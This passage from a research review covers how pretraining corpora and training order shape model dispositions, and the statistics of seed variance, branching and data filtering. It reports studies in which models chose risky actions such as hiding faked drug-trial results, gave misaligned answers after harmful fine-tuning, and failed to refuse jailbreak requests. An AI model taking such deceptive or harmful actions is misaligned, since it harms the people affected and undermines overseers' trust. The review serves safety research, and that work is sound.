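| Reinforcement learning on helpfulness | 15.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on programming | 30.3 |

Fine-tuning on programming had no significant effect, while fine-tuning on helpfulness removed 24.5 points. Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness examples interfere with moral judgement because both use the same internal representations, while programming examples mostly use different ones. They did not measure the representations. The reinforcement learning results show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret, because the two versions used different reward models (the models that score answers during training).

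Every model in the table was trained on the compassion documents, so these comparisons measure the effects of fine-tuning. They can't show how much of the drop came from losing what the documents had taught. The helpfulness data may have made the model worse at answering in general. Two of 20 sampled answers were partly garbled, and the score on control questions, which check that a model doesn't extend moral concern to things that can't feel, fell from 56 to 22 percent. Separating the two effects would require putting a model without the documents through the same two kinds of fine-tuning.

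In the earlier paper, Brazilek and Tidmarsh report that generic instruction training raised a base model's score on a 26-question version of the test from 10 percent to between 17 and 20 percent. If helpfulness training also raises the score of a model without the documents, it narrows the gap between the two models by raising the lower score as well as lowering the higher one. This is only a guess, because the questions and training data were different.

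A second test, of general moral reasoning, is less reliable. The programming model scored 25.5 points higher than the helpfulness model on the test's 67 English questions in one run, but only 2.8 points higher on the English part of a multilingual run.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh also compared a model trained on the compassion documents with one trained on questions and compassionate answers about animals. Before any further training, the document-trained model scored 76.8 percent and the other scored 40.4 percent. After training on 5,000 ordinary instruction examples, they scored 52.2 and 51.7 percent respectively. The documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the questions and answers, so the document-trained model's early lead may be due to the amount of data as much as its format.

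This loss was much faster than the one Tice and colleagues found. Brazilek and Tidmarsh think the order of training may explain the difference, since they added the documents to a model that was already an assistant, while Tice and colleagues started from base models. The two studies also used very different amounts of text.

### Values added from the start

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) tested whether values last better if they are present throughout pretraining. The researchers inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written set of principles, into about 10 percent of the documents in a web corpus. One model trained on the reflections from the beginning and another only during midtraining. The late model saw the annotated documents twice, but on the second pass it learned only from the reflections, so the two models learned from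 the same tokens and differed only in timing. A third model trained without reflections, and all three went through the same fine-tuning.

The team then gave the models moral dilemmas in which an AI could take a risky action, such as hiding faked results from a drug trial to keep the drug available. The table shows how much less often the early model chose the risky option, in percentage points.

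| Model size and pretraining | Compared with late reflections | Compared with no reflections |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | About 4 | About 2 |
| 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 19 | 18 |

The benefit of starting early grew with scale, but the two rows differ in both size and amount of text, and two points are too few to establish a trend. The benefit also didn't extend to every trait. Late reflections made models at least as resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, as early ones did.

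The early model's advantage on the dilemmas also depended on fine-tuning data written in the same voice as the reflections. Most of the advantage was absent when the model was fine-tuned on the original answers to the same prompts. Someone who used only ordinary fine-tuning data could have concluded that the reflections had almost no effect on these choices.

When Minder and colleagues trained the finished models further on 60,000 chemistry examples, all of them chose risky actions more often, but the early model still chose them most often. They did not test reinforcement learning, so the effects of early text might have survived the reasoning training in OpenAI's experiment, which used the documents late.

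### Models that match and then diverge

Two models can also behave alike at one stage of training and respond differently to the next. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started from a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B trained on about 49 billion tokens. They trained six branches from it, each on another 500 million tokens from a single source. The sources were two kinds of web text, discussion of norms for AI, safety text, mathematics and synthetic educational material. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers.

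All six branches then went through the same fine-tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, and the same preference training, which rewarded helpfulness. After fine-tuning, no other branch differed significantly from the safety branch in how often it refused harmful requests. The table compares the safety branch with the branch trained on ordinary web text, with results averaged over three seeds.

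| Measure | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals after fine-tuning (%) | 89.5 | 88.2 |
| Refusals after preference training (%) | 57.3 | 64.2 |
| Points lost in preference training | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Points lost in reinforcement learning instead | 16.9 | 6.1 |

The safety branch started slightly lower and finished higher. The interaction between the final text and preference training is 32.2 − 24.0 = 8.2 points. The effect of reinforcement learning differed even more between the branches, although the task was only to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both branches learned the task equally well, so the safety branch didn't keep its refusals by learning less.

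The benefit of safety text depended on training on it last. In a separate experiment, two branches trained on the same web and safety text in opposite orders. During preference training, refusal fell by an average of 21 points in the branch that ended with safety text and 36 points in the branch that began with it. In a repeat of the main comparison with Pythia 1B, refusal fell by 25.3 points after web text and 10.5 points after safety text.

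Lu and colleagues also included a branch with no extra text, which lost 37.8 points of refusal. The branch trained on safety text lost 13.8 points less, but 5.6 of those points come from continuing to train on web text at all. This is another case where comparing against a model given no extra documents exaggerates the effect of the documents' content.

The effect shrank as the added text became a smaller share of training. On the unadjusted test prompts, it was 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens amounted to about 1 percent of the earlier training, 3.0 points at 0.1 percent, and about 0.5 points at 0.01 percent. Olmo 3's midtraining was nearly 2 percent of its pretraining, so a final stage of realistic length could matter, although safety text would probably be only a small part of it.

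The seeds varied only the post-training, so chance in the six extra stretches of pretraining could still contribute to the effect. The effect is also narrow, since tests of sycophancy and values showed no consistent differences. The safety branch refused harmless requests more often too, so it seems to have kept a general readiness to refuse rather than better judgement about harm.

### Traces of an earlier preference

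A preference can also leave traces after later training appears to have changed it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, studied this with survey questions whose majority answers differ between two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans. They varied only the post-training data, so their results bear on pretraining only by analogy. But they could control exactly which preference the model learned first, which is hard to do with a web corpus.

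They fine-tuned three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on eleven mixtures, from no answers typical of the first group to nothing else. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which a model gives the first and the second group's majority answer, its agreement score is

n₁ / (n₁ + n₂).

A score of 0.5 means that the model favours neither group. On questions covered by the training, the models amplified the imbalance in their data. For example, if 70 percent of the examples favour one group and the model favours that group 80 percent of the time, the amplification is 10 points. Methods that ended with reinforcement learning amplified the imbalance least, and asking the models to reason before answering also reduced amplification.

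Liu and colleagues then tried to remove the preference from Llama models. A second round of fine-tuning on roughly balanced answers removed it regardless of the models' starting point. Preference training on balanced answers changed the models little, and strongly partisan models needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral. In some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture of answers restored neutrality. Whether balanced data erases an earlier difference therefore depends on the training method.

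Models with similar final preferences also differed in how easily those preferences changed. The next table covers Llama models that leaned Democratic after three stages of training. It gives the share of their Democratic answers that became Republican under two kinds of pressure.

| Preference after the first stage | Prompt demanding the opposing answer | Fine-tuning on opposing answers |
|---|---|---|
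| Democratic | 11% | 28% |
| Neutral | 54% | 41% |
| Republican | 6% | 83% |

The prompt did little to shift the models that began as Republican, but further fine-tuning easily reversed their leaning. An ordinary test of their opinions would then have grouped them with models that had leaned Democratic all along.

### Comparing before and after post-training

An auditor who tested Lu and colleagues' branches only after fine-tuning would have treated them as interchangeable. An auditor who tested only the finished models would have found a 6.9-point difference, but not that it arose because one branch lost less. Auditors therefore need to test reference models both before and after the same post-training. Post-training has removed or hidden any difference that appears only beforehand, while a difference that appears only afterwards means the pretraining text affected how the models learned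 from post-training.

Harmful fine-tuning can also expose such differences, although it didn't do so consistently with Tice and colleagues' corpora. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes midtraining designed to limit what a model learns from unsafe examples. After the same fine-tuning on risky advice, one group of models with this midtraining gave misaligned answers to 21 percent of questions similar to the fine-tuning examples, compared with 49 percent for models without it. On other questions, the rates were 17 and 41 percent.

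Testing the differences after only one post-training recipe is not enough. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compares models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that share a base model but had different post-training, and finds that they give in to users on different questions. A model's checkpoint after preference training predicts most of the questions on which the finished version gives in. A model with the same base but different post-training predicts far fewer, and the base model predicts the fewest. A difference in sycophancy between two base models therefore may not show which questions their finished versions will give in on.

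The post-training recipes should include one that closely resembles the intended product's and one unrelated to the trait, like the arithmetic task that exposed the difference in refusals. The extra training takes little compute compared with pretraining a second model.

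## What do open model suites offer, and how large are the differences that chance alone makes?

With an open suite, researchers can search the corpus for the likely source of a trait, retrain a model with one change, or start a new run from a late checkpoint. Some suites also include several runs of the same recipe with different seeds, which show how much two models can differ by chance.

### Searching, retraining and branching

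Searching the corpus is the cheapest option. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, looked for the word associations behind stereotypes. Their tests use pairs of nearly identical sentences, for example one that calls the people of a country lazy and one that calls them diligent. A model's bias score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50 means no overall preference. The team then measured how strongly a sample of the model's own corpus links the words in each sentence, using pointwise mutual information:

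PMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is the probability that words a and b occur together, and p(a) p(b) is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B leaned more towards the stereotype on pairs where the corpus favoured the stereotyped wording. This correlation was absent in the untrained models but consistently significant from step 2,000 onwards, which is less than 2 percent of the way through Pythia's pretraining.

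A correlation like this suggests where a trait came from but can't establish it, because text that links two words also differs from other text in many other ways. To test the cause directly, researchers have to change the text and retrain the model, either from the beginning or from a late checkpoint, which takes less compute.

In an early example of branching, Biderman and colleagues (2023) retrained Pythia models of four sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training. They also restored the saved state of the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, so that training could resume where it had left off. Each model then trained on the same text in the same order as before, except that feminine pronouns replaced the masculine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also ran a longer branch of 63 billion tokens.

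One of their tests, WinoBias, measures whether a model matches pronouns to occupations according to stereotype. Stereotyped answers became less common at every model size, and the largest model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. Bias also fell on the gender questions of CrowS-Pairs, most clearly in the larger models. Yahia and colleagues later used CrowS-Pairs as one of their two tests. Performance on a general language test hardly changed.

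Biderman and colleagues point out that two different corpora would have differed in many ways, and that even the order of the data might affect bias. Branching kept these other factors fixed. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since it used base models without post-training and measured only which words the models assigned higher probability. Researchers still use the method, however, and Lu and colleagues used it to study refusal.

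### Twenty-five corpora in fourteen sizes

Researchers can compare whole corpora without training anything by using the models released with *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). The team, led from Ai2, trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora in 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds for each combination. Some of the corpora are well-known collections of web text. Others are variants that leave out one source, such as Reddit or computer code, mix two collections, or keep only the documents that a quality filter rates highly. For all but the largest models, the team stopped the runs with the second and third seeds after a quarter of the planned training.

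Magnusson and colleagues tested whether developers can choose a corpus for a large model by training small models. For each of the 300 possible pairs of 25 corpora, they checked whether the corpus that did better in small models also did better at 1 billion parameters, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better corpus for about 80 percent of the pairs, compared with half for guessing. None of eight methods that extrapolate from several model sizes predicted better for the same amount of compute.

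Some benchmarks were much easier to predict than others. Prediction works well if scores differ widely between corpora, or if they vary little between repeated runs on the same corpus. Scoring the small models by the probability they assigned to the correct answer also often helped, because that probability may rise before a small model starts to choose the answer.

This success may not carry over to dispositions. Accuracy on science questions generally rises with model size, and a corpus that improves it probably does so at most sizes. But a disposition may appear only above a certain size, as one did in the invented trading world. Post-training can also reverse the ranking of two corpora, as it did for toxic language.

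Changes to the pretraining data seemed to have inconsistent effects on the stereotype scores of the DataDecide models. Yahia and colleagues found that keeping only the 10 percent of documents rated highest by one quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points for another. Removing Reddit raised the score for racial stereotypes on one of their two tests and lowered it on the other. They tested only one run per corpus, so some of these inconsistencies may be due to chance.

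A ranking based on small models can also get most pairs right and still lead to a bad choice. Suppose it puts the worst of 25 corpora first and the other 24 in the right order. It gets only 24 of the 300 pairs wrong, so it is 92 percent accurate, but a developer who follows it picks the worst corpus. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) calculates the most a choice can lose, given a published measure of agreement. For 25 candidates and a pairwise accuracy of 80 percent, its formula puts no limit on the loss, though an extreme loss is unlikely in practice.

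### Texts inserted at random

Most of the DataDecide corpora differ in millions of documents. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) makes a much smaller and more precise change to study memorization. Its eight main models cover every combination of two sizes (1 or 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training (100 or 500 billion tokens) and two versions of the corpus. One version is ordinary web text, and the other is the same text plus book passages, biographies, chat logs and benchmark questions, which make up 0.08 percent of the 100-billion-token corpus.

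A two-by-two-by-two design provides more information per run than separate experiments would. The eight models form four pairs that differ only in the inserted text, so researchers can average four differences. If the effect and the seed variance are the same in all four pairs, the standard error of the average is half that of a single difference. Researchers can also see whether the effect depends on model size or the amount of training text. In this case it depended on both, as larger models memorized more and models trained on more text memorized less.

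Wei and colleagues also chose at random how many times each text would appear, from zero to 256. They can therefore compare a biography that a model saw 16 times with one that the same model never saw. Chance in the training run affects both biographies, so this comparison doesn't need a second model.

The inserted texts could have interfered with one another. For example, repeating a benchmark question many times might have changed how well the model memorized a biography. To check this, the team trained three more models with 1 billion parameters, one with only the copyright texts, one with only the privacy texts and one with only the benchmark questions. On each kind of text, the model trained with all the inserted texts behaved like the model trained with only that kind. This check tests for interference between the three groups, but not between individual texts.

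Hubble measures what models remember, and its design would be harder to use for studying dispositions. A model can remember one biography and not another, but it can't be both generally honest and generally dishonest. Researchers could perhaps assign traits at random to a hundred invented characters and then ask the model to play each one. They would have to repeat the interference check, because dispositions seem to spread more easily than facts, as in emergent misalignment.

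### Ten runs of the same recipe

To measure the effect of chance, researchers need models that differ only in their seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine training runs to the existing one for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All 50 models were trained on the Pile. The seed determined the starting weights and how documents were shuffled and packed into training sequences.

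Most of what the team measured was stable. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy, went through the same phases of learning at about the same time, and represented grammar and topics about equally well. But similar accuracy did not mean identical answers. The team compared individual answers with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is how often two models agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. On two sets of science questions, kappa settled at about 0.5. With four equally common answers, that means two models chose the same one only about 62 percent of the time.

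Two runs of the 410-million-parameter model, seeds 3 and 4, were outliers. Their training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, jumped, and their accuracy fell more than two standard deviations below the average for that size. Statistics of their weights looked unusual well before their scores dropped, but predicting poor performance reliably took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

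Only the gender bias tests measured anything close to a disposition, and their results varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the tests are unreliable and that the models' real biases differ less than the results do. Even a reliable test of this kind would measure only a limited sort of disposition, a tendency to assign higher probability to certain sentences. These models had no post-training and were too small for meaningful tests of deception or power-seeking.

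Yahia and colleagues later tested the ten 410-million-parameter models for a wider range of stereotypes, using CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. The standard deviation between seeds was 1.21 points for the overall CrowS-Pairs score and 0.84 points for StereoSet. For the CrowS-Pairs items about physical appearance, it was 5.91 points, with scores from 45.8 (33 of 72 sentence pairs) to 65.3 (47 of 72). This larger variation is partly due to the small number of pairs. An average over many kinds of stereotype can therefore vary little between seeds even when the scores for individual kinds vary a lot.

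Seeds 3 and 4, the two outliers, also had the two lowest overall CrowS-Pairs scores. Without them, the standard deviation falls from 1.21 to 0.73 points. Seed 4's training run had gone badly, yet its score of 48.8 was one of the closest to no preference. Someone who had only that run might have concluded that its recipe produces unusually fair models.

These figures make the differences between corpora look less impressive. Across the 25 DataDecide corpora, the standard deviation of the overall score was 1.77 points on CrowS-Pairs and 1.14 on StereoSet. Because there was only one run per corpus, that spread includes chance:

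observed variance = variance due to the corpus + seed variance

If seeds caused as much variance in the DataDecide models as in the Pythia models, they would account for 47 percent (1.21²/1.77²) of the variance on CrowS-Pairs and 54 percent on StereoSet. This estimate is rough because the DataDecide models are larger and have a different design.

### Seed variance in refusal

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about a disposition. The researchers took all 75 complete DataDecide runs at 1 billion parameters, three for each corpus, and gave each base model the same safety training twice, with different post-training seeds. They sent all 150 resulting models 3,212 harmful requests written as jailbreaks, collected 20 answers to each, and counted how often the models failed to refuse.

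| Source of the variation in how often models failed to refuse | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 49% | 12–70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16–59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11–37% |

Chance in the two stages together mattered about as much as the corpus, although the intervals are wide. A single model's score typically differed from the long-run average for its corpus by 3.44 points, and those averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 points across corpora. When Chang and colleagues compared two corpora using one model from each, they got the opposite order from the six-model averages in 23.4 percent of cases. Ranking corpora by refusal with one full-size model per corpus is therefore less reliable than ranking them by benchmark accuracy with one model about a seventh of that size.

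Chance had an even larger effect on which requests the models failed to refuse. The table gives the average correlation, across requests, between two models' rates of failing to refuse.

| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model, with different post-training seeds | 0.984 |
| The same corpus, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither corpus nor pretraining run | 0.779 |

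Most of the drop came from changing the run, and changing the corpus as well added little. Refusal patterns were distinctive enough for the team to match all 75 base models across the two rounds of safety training. With only 50 randomly chosen requests, the match was still correct 98 percent of the time.

Chance differences are a problem for model diffing. An auditor who compares two separately pretrained models request by request will find many repeatable differences, most of which may have nothing to do with the corpora. To find those that do, the auditor needs several pretraining runs per corpus and should keep only the differences that recur across them.

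### Starting weights, data order and hardware

Researchers can, in principle, separate the effects of starting weights and data order by changing one at a time. PolyPythias includes six extra runs with 160 million parameters for this purpose, three with only the data order changed and three with only the starting weights changed. Chang and colleagues made similar runs with 1 billion parameters and found that sharing one of the two made no detectable difference. The correlation was 0.822 for models that shared only their starting weights, 0.822 for models that shared only their data order, and 0.823 for models that shared neither.

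Using the same starting weights and data order made surprisingly little difference. The team repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, which kept both the same. The repeats correlated at 0.844 with the original and with each other, compared with 0.814 for different seeds and 0.985 for models that shared a base model. Processors working in parallel don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding slightly, and these differences can grow over a long training run.

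Giving two corpus variants the same seed is therefore not enough. It is still good practice, but the runs will probably diverge anyway. Models that branch from a late checkpoint have much more in common because they share most of their training.

### How large a difference has to be

Let *s* be the standard deviation of a score between runs of the same recipe. If a researcher trains one model on each of two corpora, chance affects both scores, so the variance of their difference is *s*² + *s*² = 2*s*². If the corpora have no effect and the scores are roughly normally distributed, the difference will stay within

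1.96 × √2 × *s* ≈ 2.77*s*

95 percent of the time. A larger gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the unfiltered base model made misaligned choices about 45 percent of the time, the one with extra documents about misbehaving AI 51 percent, and the filtered one 31 percent. Nobody has measured *s* for these questions in models of that size. If *s* is 3 points, the threshold is 8.3 points, so the rise from 45 to 51 could easily be chance, but the drop from 45 to 31 could not. If *s* is 5 points, the threshold is 13.9 points, and the drop, which is 13.8 points before rounding, is just below it.

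The effect of filtering on the finished assistants is less certain, because the gap there was only 9.6 points, which exceeds the threshold only if *s* is below about 3.5. The documents about well-behaved AI produced a gap of 28.6 points even after post-training, which exceeds the threshold for any *s* up to about 10, so their effect is much more certain.

With *n* runs for each corpus, the threshold for the difference between the two averages is

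1.96 × *s* × √(2/*n*).

The next table compares one run with three, using both assumed values and some measured ones.

| Score | *s* | Threshold with one run each | Threshold with three runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall CrowS-Pairs score, Pythia 410M | 1.21 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Failing to refuse jailbreaks, DataDecide 1B | 3.44 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Stereotypes about physical appearance, Pythia 410M | 5.91 | 16.4 | 9.5 |
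| Assumed value | 3 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Assumed value | 5 | 13.9 | 8.0 |

If *s* is 3, three runs each would be enough to distinguish an average of 45 from one of 51. If *s* is 5, three runs each would not be enough, but a gap of 14 points would now be well above the threshold.

These thresholds assume that the researcher already knows *s*, which can't be estimated from one run per corpus. With three runs for each of two corpora, the estimate rests on only six models, so the researcher has to replace 1.96 with 2.78 to allow for the uncertainty. If the estimate is 3 points, the threshold rises from 4.8 to 6.8, and a 6-point gap is inconclusive again. Estimating *s* from four corpora with three runs each lowers the threshold to 5.6, provided that *s* is the same for all four.

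A small gap doesn't show that a corpus has no effect. If the true effect equals the threshold, the measured gap will fall below it half the time. With one run per corpus, an effect has to be about 4*s*, or 12 points if *s* is 3, to have an 80 percent chance of being detected.

An auditor also needs a higher threshold when looking for any difference instead of testing one named beforehand. If two corpora have the same effects and the auditor compares 100 unrelated traits, about five of the differences will exceed the ordinary threshold by chance. To keep the risk of even one false alarm near 5 percent, the auditor would need to replace 1.96 with about 3.5. With *s* at 3 points and one run per corpus, the threshold would then be a gap of almost 15 points.

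Outliers also complicate these comparisons. Two of the ten Pythia runs with 410 million parameters went wrong, which is more than you would expect from a normal distribution. Researchers should check the training loss for sudden jumps before comparing models, although a run can be unusual even if its loss has no such jumps.

### What error bars over prompts measure

Tice and colleagues report standard errors of about 2 points. If these covered all the uncertainty, the threshold for a significant difference would be about 1.96 × √2 × 2 = 5.5 points, and the increase from 45 to 51 percent would look significant. But the standard errors reflect only how precisely the team measured two particular models, and leave out how much another model trained on the same corpus would differ.

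If the score varies between wordings with a standard deviation *v*, and the researcher averages over *m* independent wordings, the variance of a model's score is roughly

*r*² + *v*²/*m*,

where *r* is the standard deviation of the models' true scores between runs. More wordings shrink the second term but leave the first as it is. With a thousand wordings, the error bars would almost disappear and *r* would be just as large. Researchers who measure one person from each of two towns have the same problem. Measuring both people again will not show which town has the taller inhabitants.

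Agreement between tests doesn't rule out chance either. The filtered assistant did better than the unfiltered one under every system prompt, but every test compared the same two models. If one of them was unusual by chance, it could have been unusual on every test.

Itzhak and colleagues repeated only the fine-tuning, so they did not measure the variance between pretraining runs. In the refusal experiment, that variance was larger than the variance between post-training seeds.

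### What repeated runs cost

Pretraining takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. For one of Tice and colleagues' models, which has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, that is about 2.3 × 10²² operations. An H100, a processor widely used for training, performs perhaps 300 to 400 trillion useful operations per second, so a run takes roughly 20,000 H100-hours. At $1.75 an hour, this is consistent with the reported cost of about $35,000 per model.

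| Plan for four corpora | Runs | H100-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run each | 4 | 80,000 | $140,000 |
| Three runs of the unfiltered model, one of each of the others | 6 | 120,000 | $210,000 |
| Three runs each | 12 | 240,000 | $420,000 |

The second plan is a reasonable compromise, because every other model is compared with the unfiltered one. Repeating only the unfiltered model's training, for three runs in total, lowers the threshold for each comparison from 2.77*s* to 1.96 × √(1 + 1/3) × *s*, or 2.26*s*. If *s* is 3 points, the threshold falls from 8.3 points to 6.8. The three runs would also give a first, very rough estimate of *s*.

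DataDecide took about 820,000 H100-hours in total, enough for 41 training runs at 6.9 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues mention ten 7-billion-parameter models that differ only in their starting weights. Each took about 15,000 hours on the older A100 processor, but according to van der Wal and colleagues, the checkpoints are not public.

Branching is far cheaper. Repeating only the 50 billion tokens of midtraining would take about 1,800 H100-hours per model. It also makes small effects easier to detect. If ρ is the correlation between the scores of two models due to the training they share, the threshold for one run each becomes

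1.96 × *s* × √(2(1 − ρ)).

When ρ is 0.75, for example, it is half as large. But all the branches inherit whatever was unusual about the original run. An effect that appears in every branch from one checkpoint might not appear in branches from another, so researchers should branch from at least two or three separately pretrained models.

They could also estimate *s* on small models first. A DataDecide model with 1 billion parameters takes about a thirtieth of the compute of a 6.9-billion-parameter run, so ten seeds would take about a third as much as one large run. The estimate may not hold at the larger size, and small models may be unable to understand questions about deception or power. If they choose answers mostly by position, their scores will all be close to 50 percent and the estimate of *s* will be misleadingly small.

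## What else changes when the corpus changes?

Repeated training runs show how much of the difference between two models could be due to chance, but not which difference between the corpora caused the rest. A researcher who filters out text about AI also removes some text about other things, replaces what was removed with other text, and produces a model with less knowledge. Each of these side effects is a possible confound, a second difference that could produce the result or hide it. Testing for a confound usually requires a control arm, an additional model that has the side effect without the change under study.

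### A model from 1930 and its twin

An extreme way to change a corpus is to leave out everything published after 1930. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a 13-billion-parameter model this way, on 260 billion tokens of English text including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of web text. They offer the twin on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, under the account talkie-lm, for controlled comparisons between vintage and modern models.

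Nearly all current language models learned from the web, either directly or from the output of other models. Levine and colleagues ask how much of what researchers know about language models is true of human language and culture in general, and how much is true only of the web. They hope models trained on other sources will help answer this, including for findings about dispositions.

The two corpora differ in almost every way. On average, talkie does worse than its twin on standard tests. Removing questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930 roughly halves the gap, so about half of it reflects things talkie had no chance to learn. The two models perform similarly on core language understanding and numeracy. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor scans and a different mix of subjects explain the rest of the gap. If talkie turned out to be more honest than its twin, any of these differences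 could be the cause.

### How precisely can a filter cut?

A topic filter changes the corpus much less, but it also removes text on neighbouring topics. For example, a filter for text about AI might remove most writing on surveillance, factory automation and computer crime. If a model trained on the filtered corpus deceives less, that could be because its training data contained less about deceptive machines, or less about deceptive people who use machines.

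*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) shows how crude keywords can be. The team filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for 6.9-billion-parameter models so that the models would lack that knowledge. (Tice and colleagues later used this project's unfiltered model in their own study.) The team first selected documents that contained at least two terms from a list, then used a small language model trained as a classifier to judge whether each one really dealt with the target subject. The keywords matched 8.42 percent of pretraining documents, but with the classifier at its most lenient setting, the team removed only 0.94 percent. By that standard, almost nine in ten of the matched documents contained the terms without really dealing with the subject.

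The next table gives the main results in percent. In the first test, the model chooses among four answers about the target topic. In the second, it scores each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing would get about 25 percent on either test. MMLU covers general knowledge, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in midtraining | Target, four choices | Target, separate answers | MMLU | LAMBADA |
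|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 47.1 |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 47.3 |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 54.1 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 51.8 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 48.9 |

Every filter brought the second score close to chance, while MMLU fell by less than two points. O'Brien and colleagues report no net loss of ability outside biology. They scored harmless high-school and college biology separately because a filter like this is most likely to damage knowledge of closely related subjects.

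*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters individual tokens instead of whole documents. It aims to remove medical capabilities while keeping those in the neighbouring field of biology. A classifier marks each token as medical or not, so an article on growing vegetables that mentions salmonella loses a few words instead of being removed entirely. In one version, the model still reads the medical tokens, but training ignores its predictions of them. In the other, training also ignores those predictions, and a placeholder replaces the medical tokens in the text the model reads.

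Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered data. When they replaced medical tokens with placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, slightly worse in biology, and not noticeably worse in other subjects. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering also harmed biology less than document filtering did for the same loss in medicine.

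The classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11 percent of tokens. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective.

It is less clear that such precision would help with dispositions. Medical facts are stated in recognisable words, but a character's ruthlessness may be spread over a whole plot. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the corpus, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which require no particular knowledge. They tested another team's models, trained on text filtered for harmful content, and found that these did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Rathi and Radford, however, expect their results to extend to filtering against misalignment. Tice and colleagues' filtered model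 made harmful choices less often, which is some evidence for Rathi and Radford's view if none of the confounds below explains it.

Researchers could test for the effect of neighbouring topics by training a model on a corpus that keeps the target documents but omits those that the keywords catch and the classifier clears. If this model changes as much as the fully filtered one, the target topic is probably not the cause. For biology, O'Brien and colleagues have already released models trained on strictly and leniently filtered data, which differ mainly in these neighbouring documents.

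### Repeated documents and changed order

Filtering makes a corpus smaller, so researchers usually add replacement text to keep the amount of training the same. Tice and colleagues drew replacements at random from the remaining documents, which gave those documents about 10 percent more weight. If the remaining text contains a lot of patient customer service, the filtered model trains on more of it, and a researcher might wrongly attribute any resulting increase in patience to the removal of text about AI.

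The LAMBADA scores in the table show how much an unrelated result can change. LAMBADA tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage, which has little to do with dangerous viruses. The two models whose midtraining data went through the classifier scored 54 and 52 percent, while the other three scored between 47 and 49. O'Brien and colleagues had replaced the documents removed from that midtraining data with others that the keywords caught and the classifier cleared, to keep the share of scientific text about the same. These replacements may have helped, or the difference may be due to chance, because there is only one model of each kind. Either way, the scores are not good evidence that removing text about biological weapons improves reading comprehension.

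The control is a model trained after removing the same amount of text at random and filling the gaps in the same way. If that model also makes fewer harmful choices than the one trained on unfiltered data, the missing topic isn't needed to explain the change. Tice and colleagues did not train such a model.

Removing a document also shifts every later one, so two runs with the same seed soon train on different batches. A random change of order is not a serious problem by itself, since it is part of the seed variance measured by repeating runs, but a systematic change is a bigger problem. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the smaller corpus. This probably put the repeated documents at the end of pretraining, where text can have an unusually strong effect on a base model.

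The order of the training data can matter even when the text is identical. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) took text that had produced good results when sorted from easy to difficult, shuffled it and trained again. Models trained on the sorted text performed better. But sorting by one property may also sort by another. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares Pythia models trained in a random order and in three orders based on linguistic difficulty. Sorting by difficulty also changed when the models reached each kind of source, so the experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of source order. The differences in training stability between the orders were smaller in larger models.

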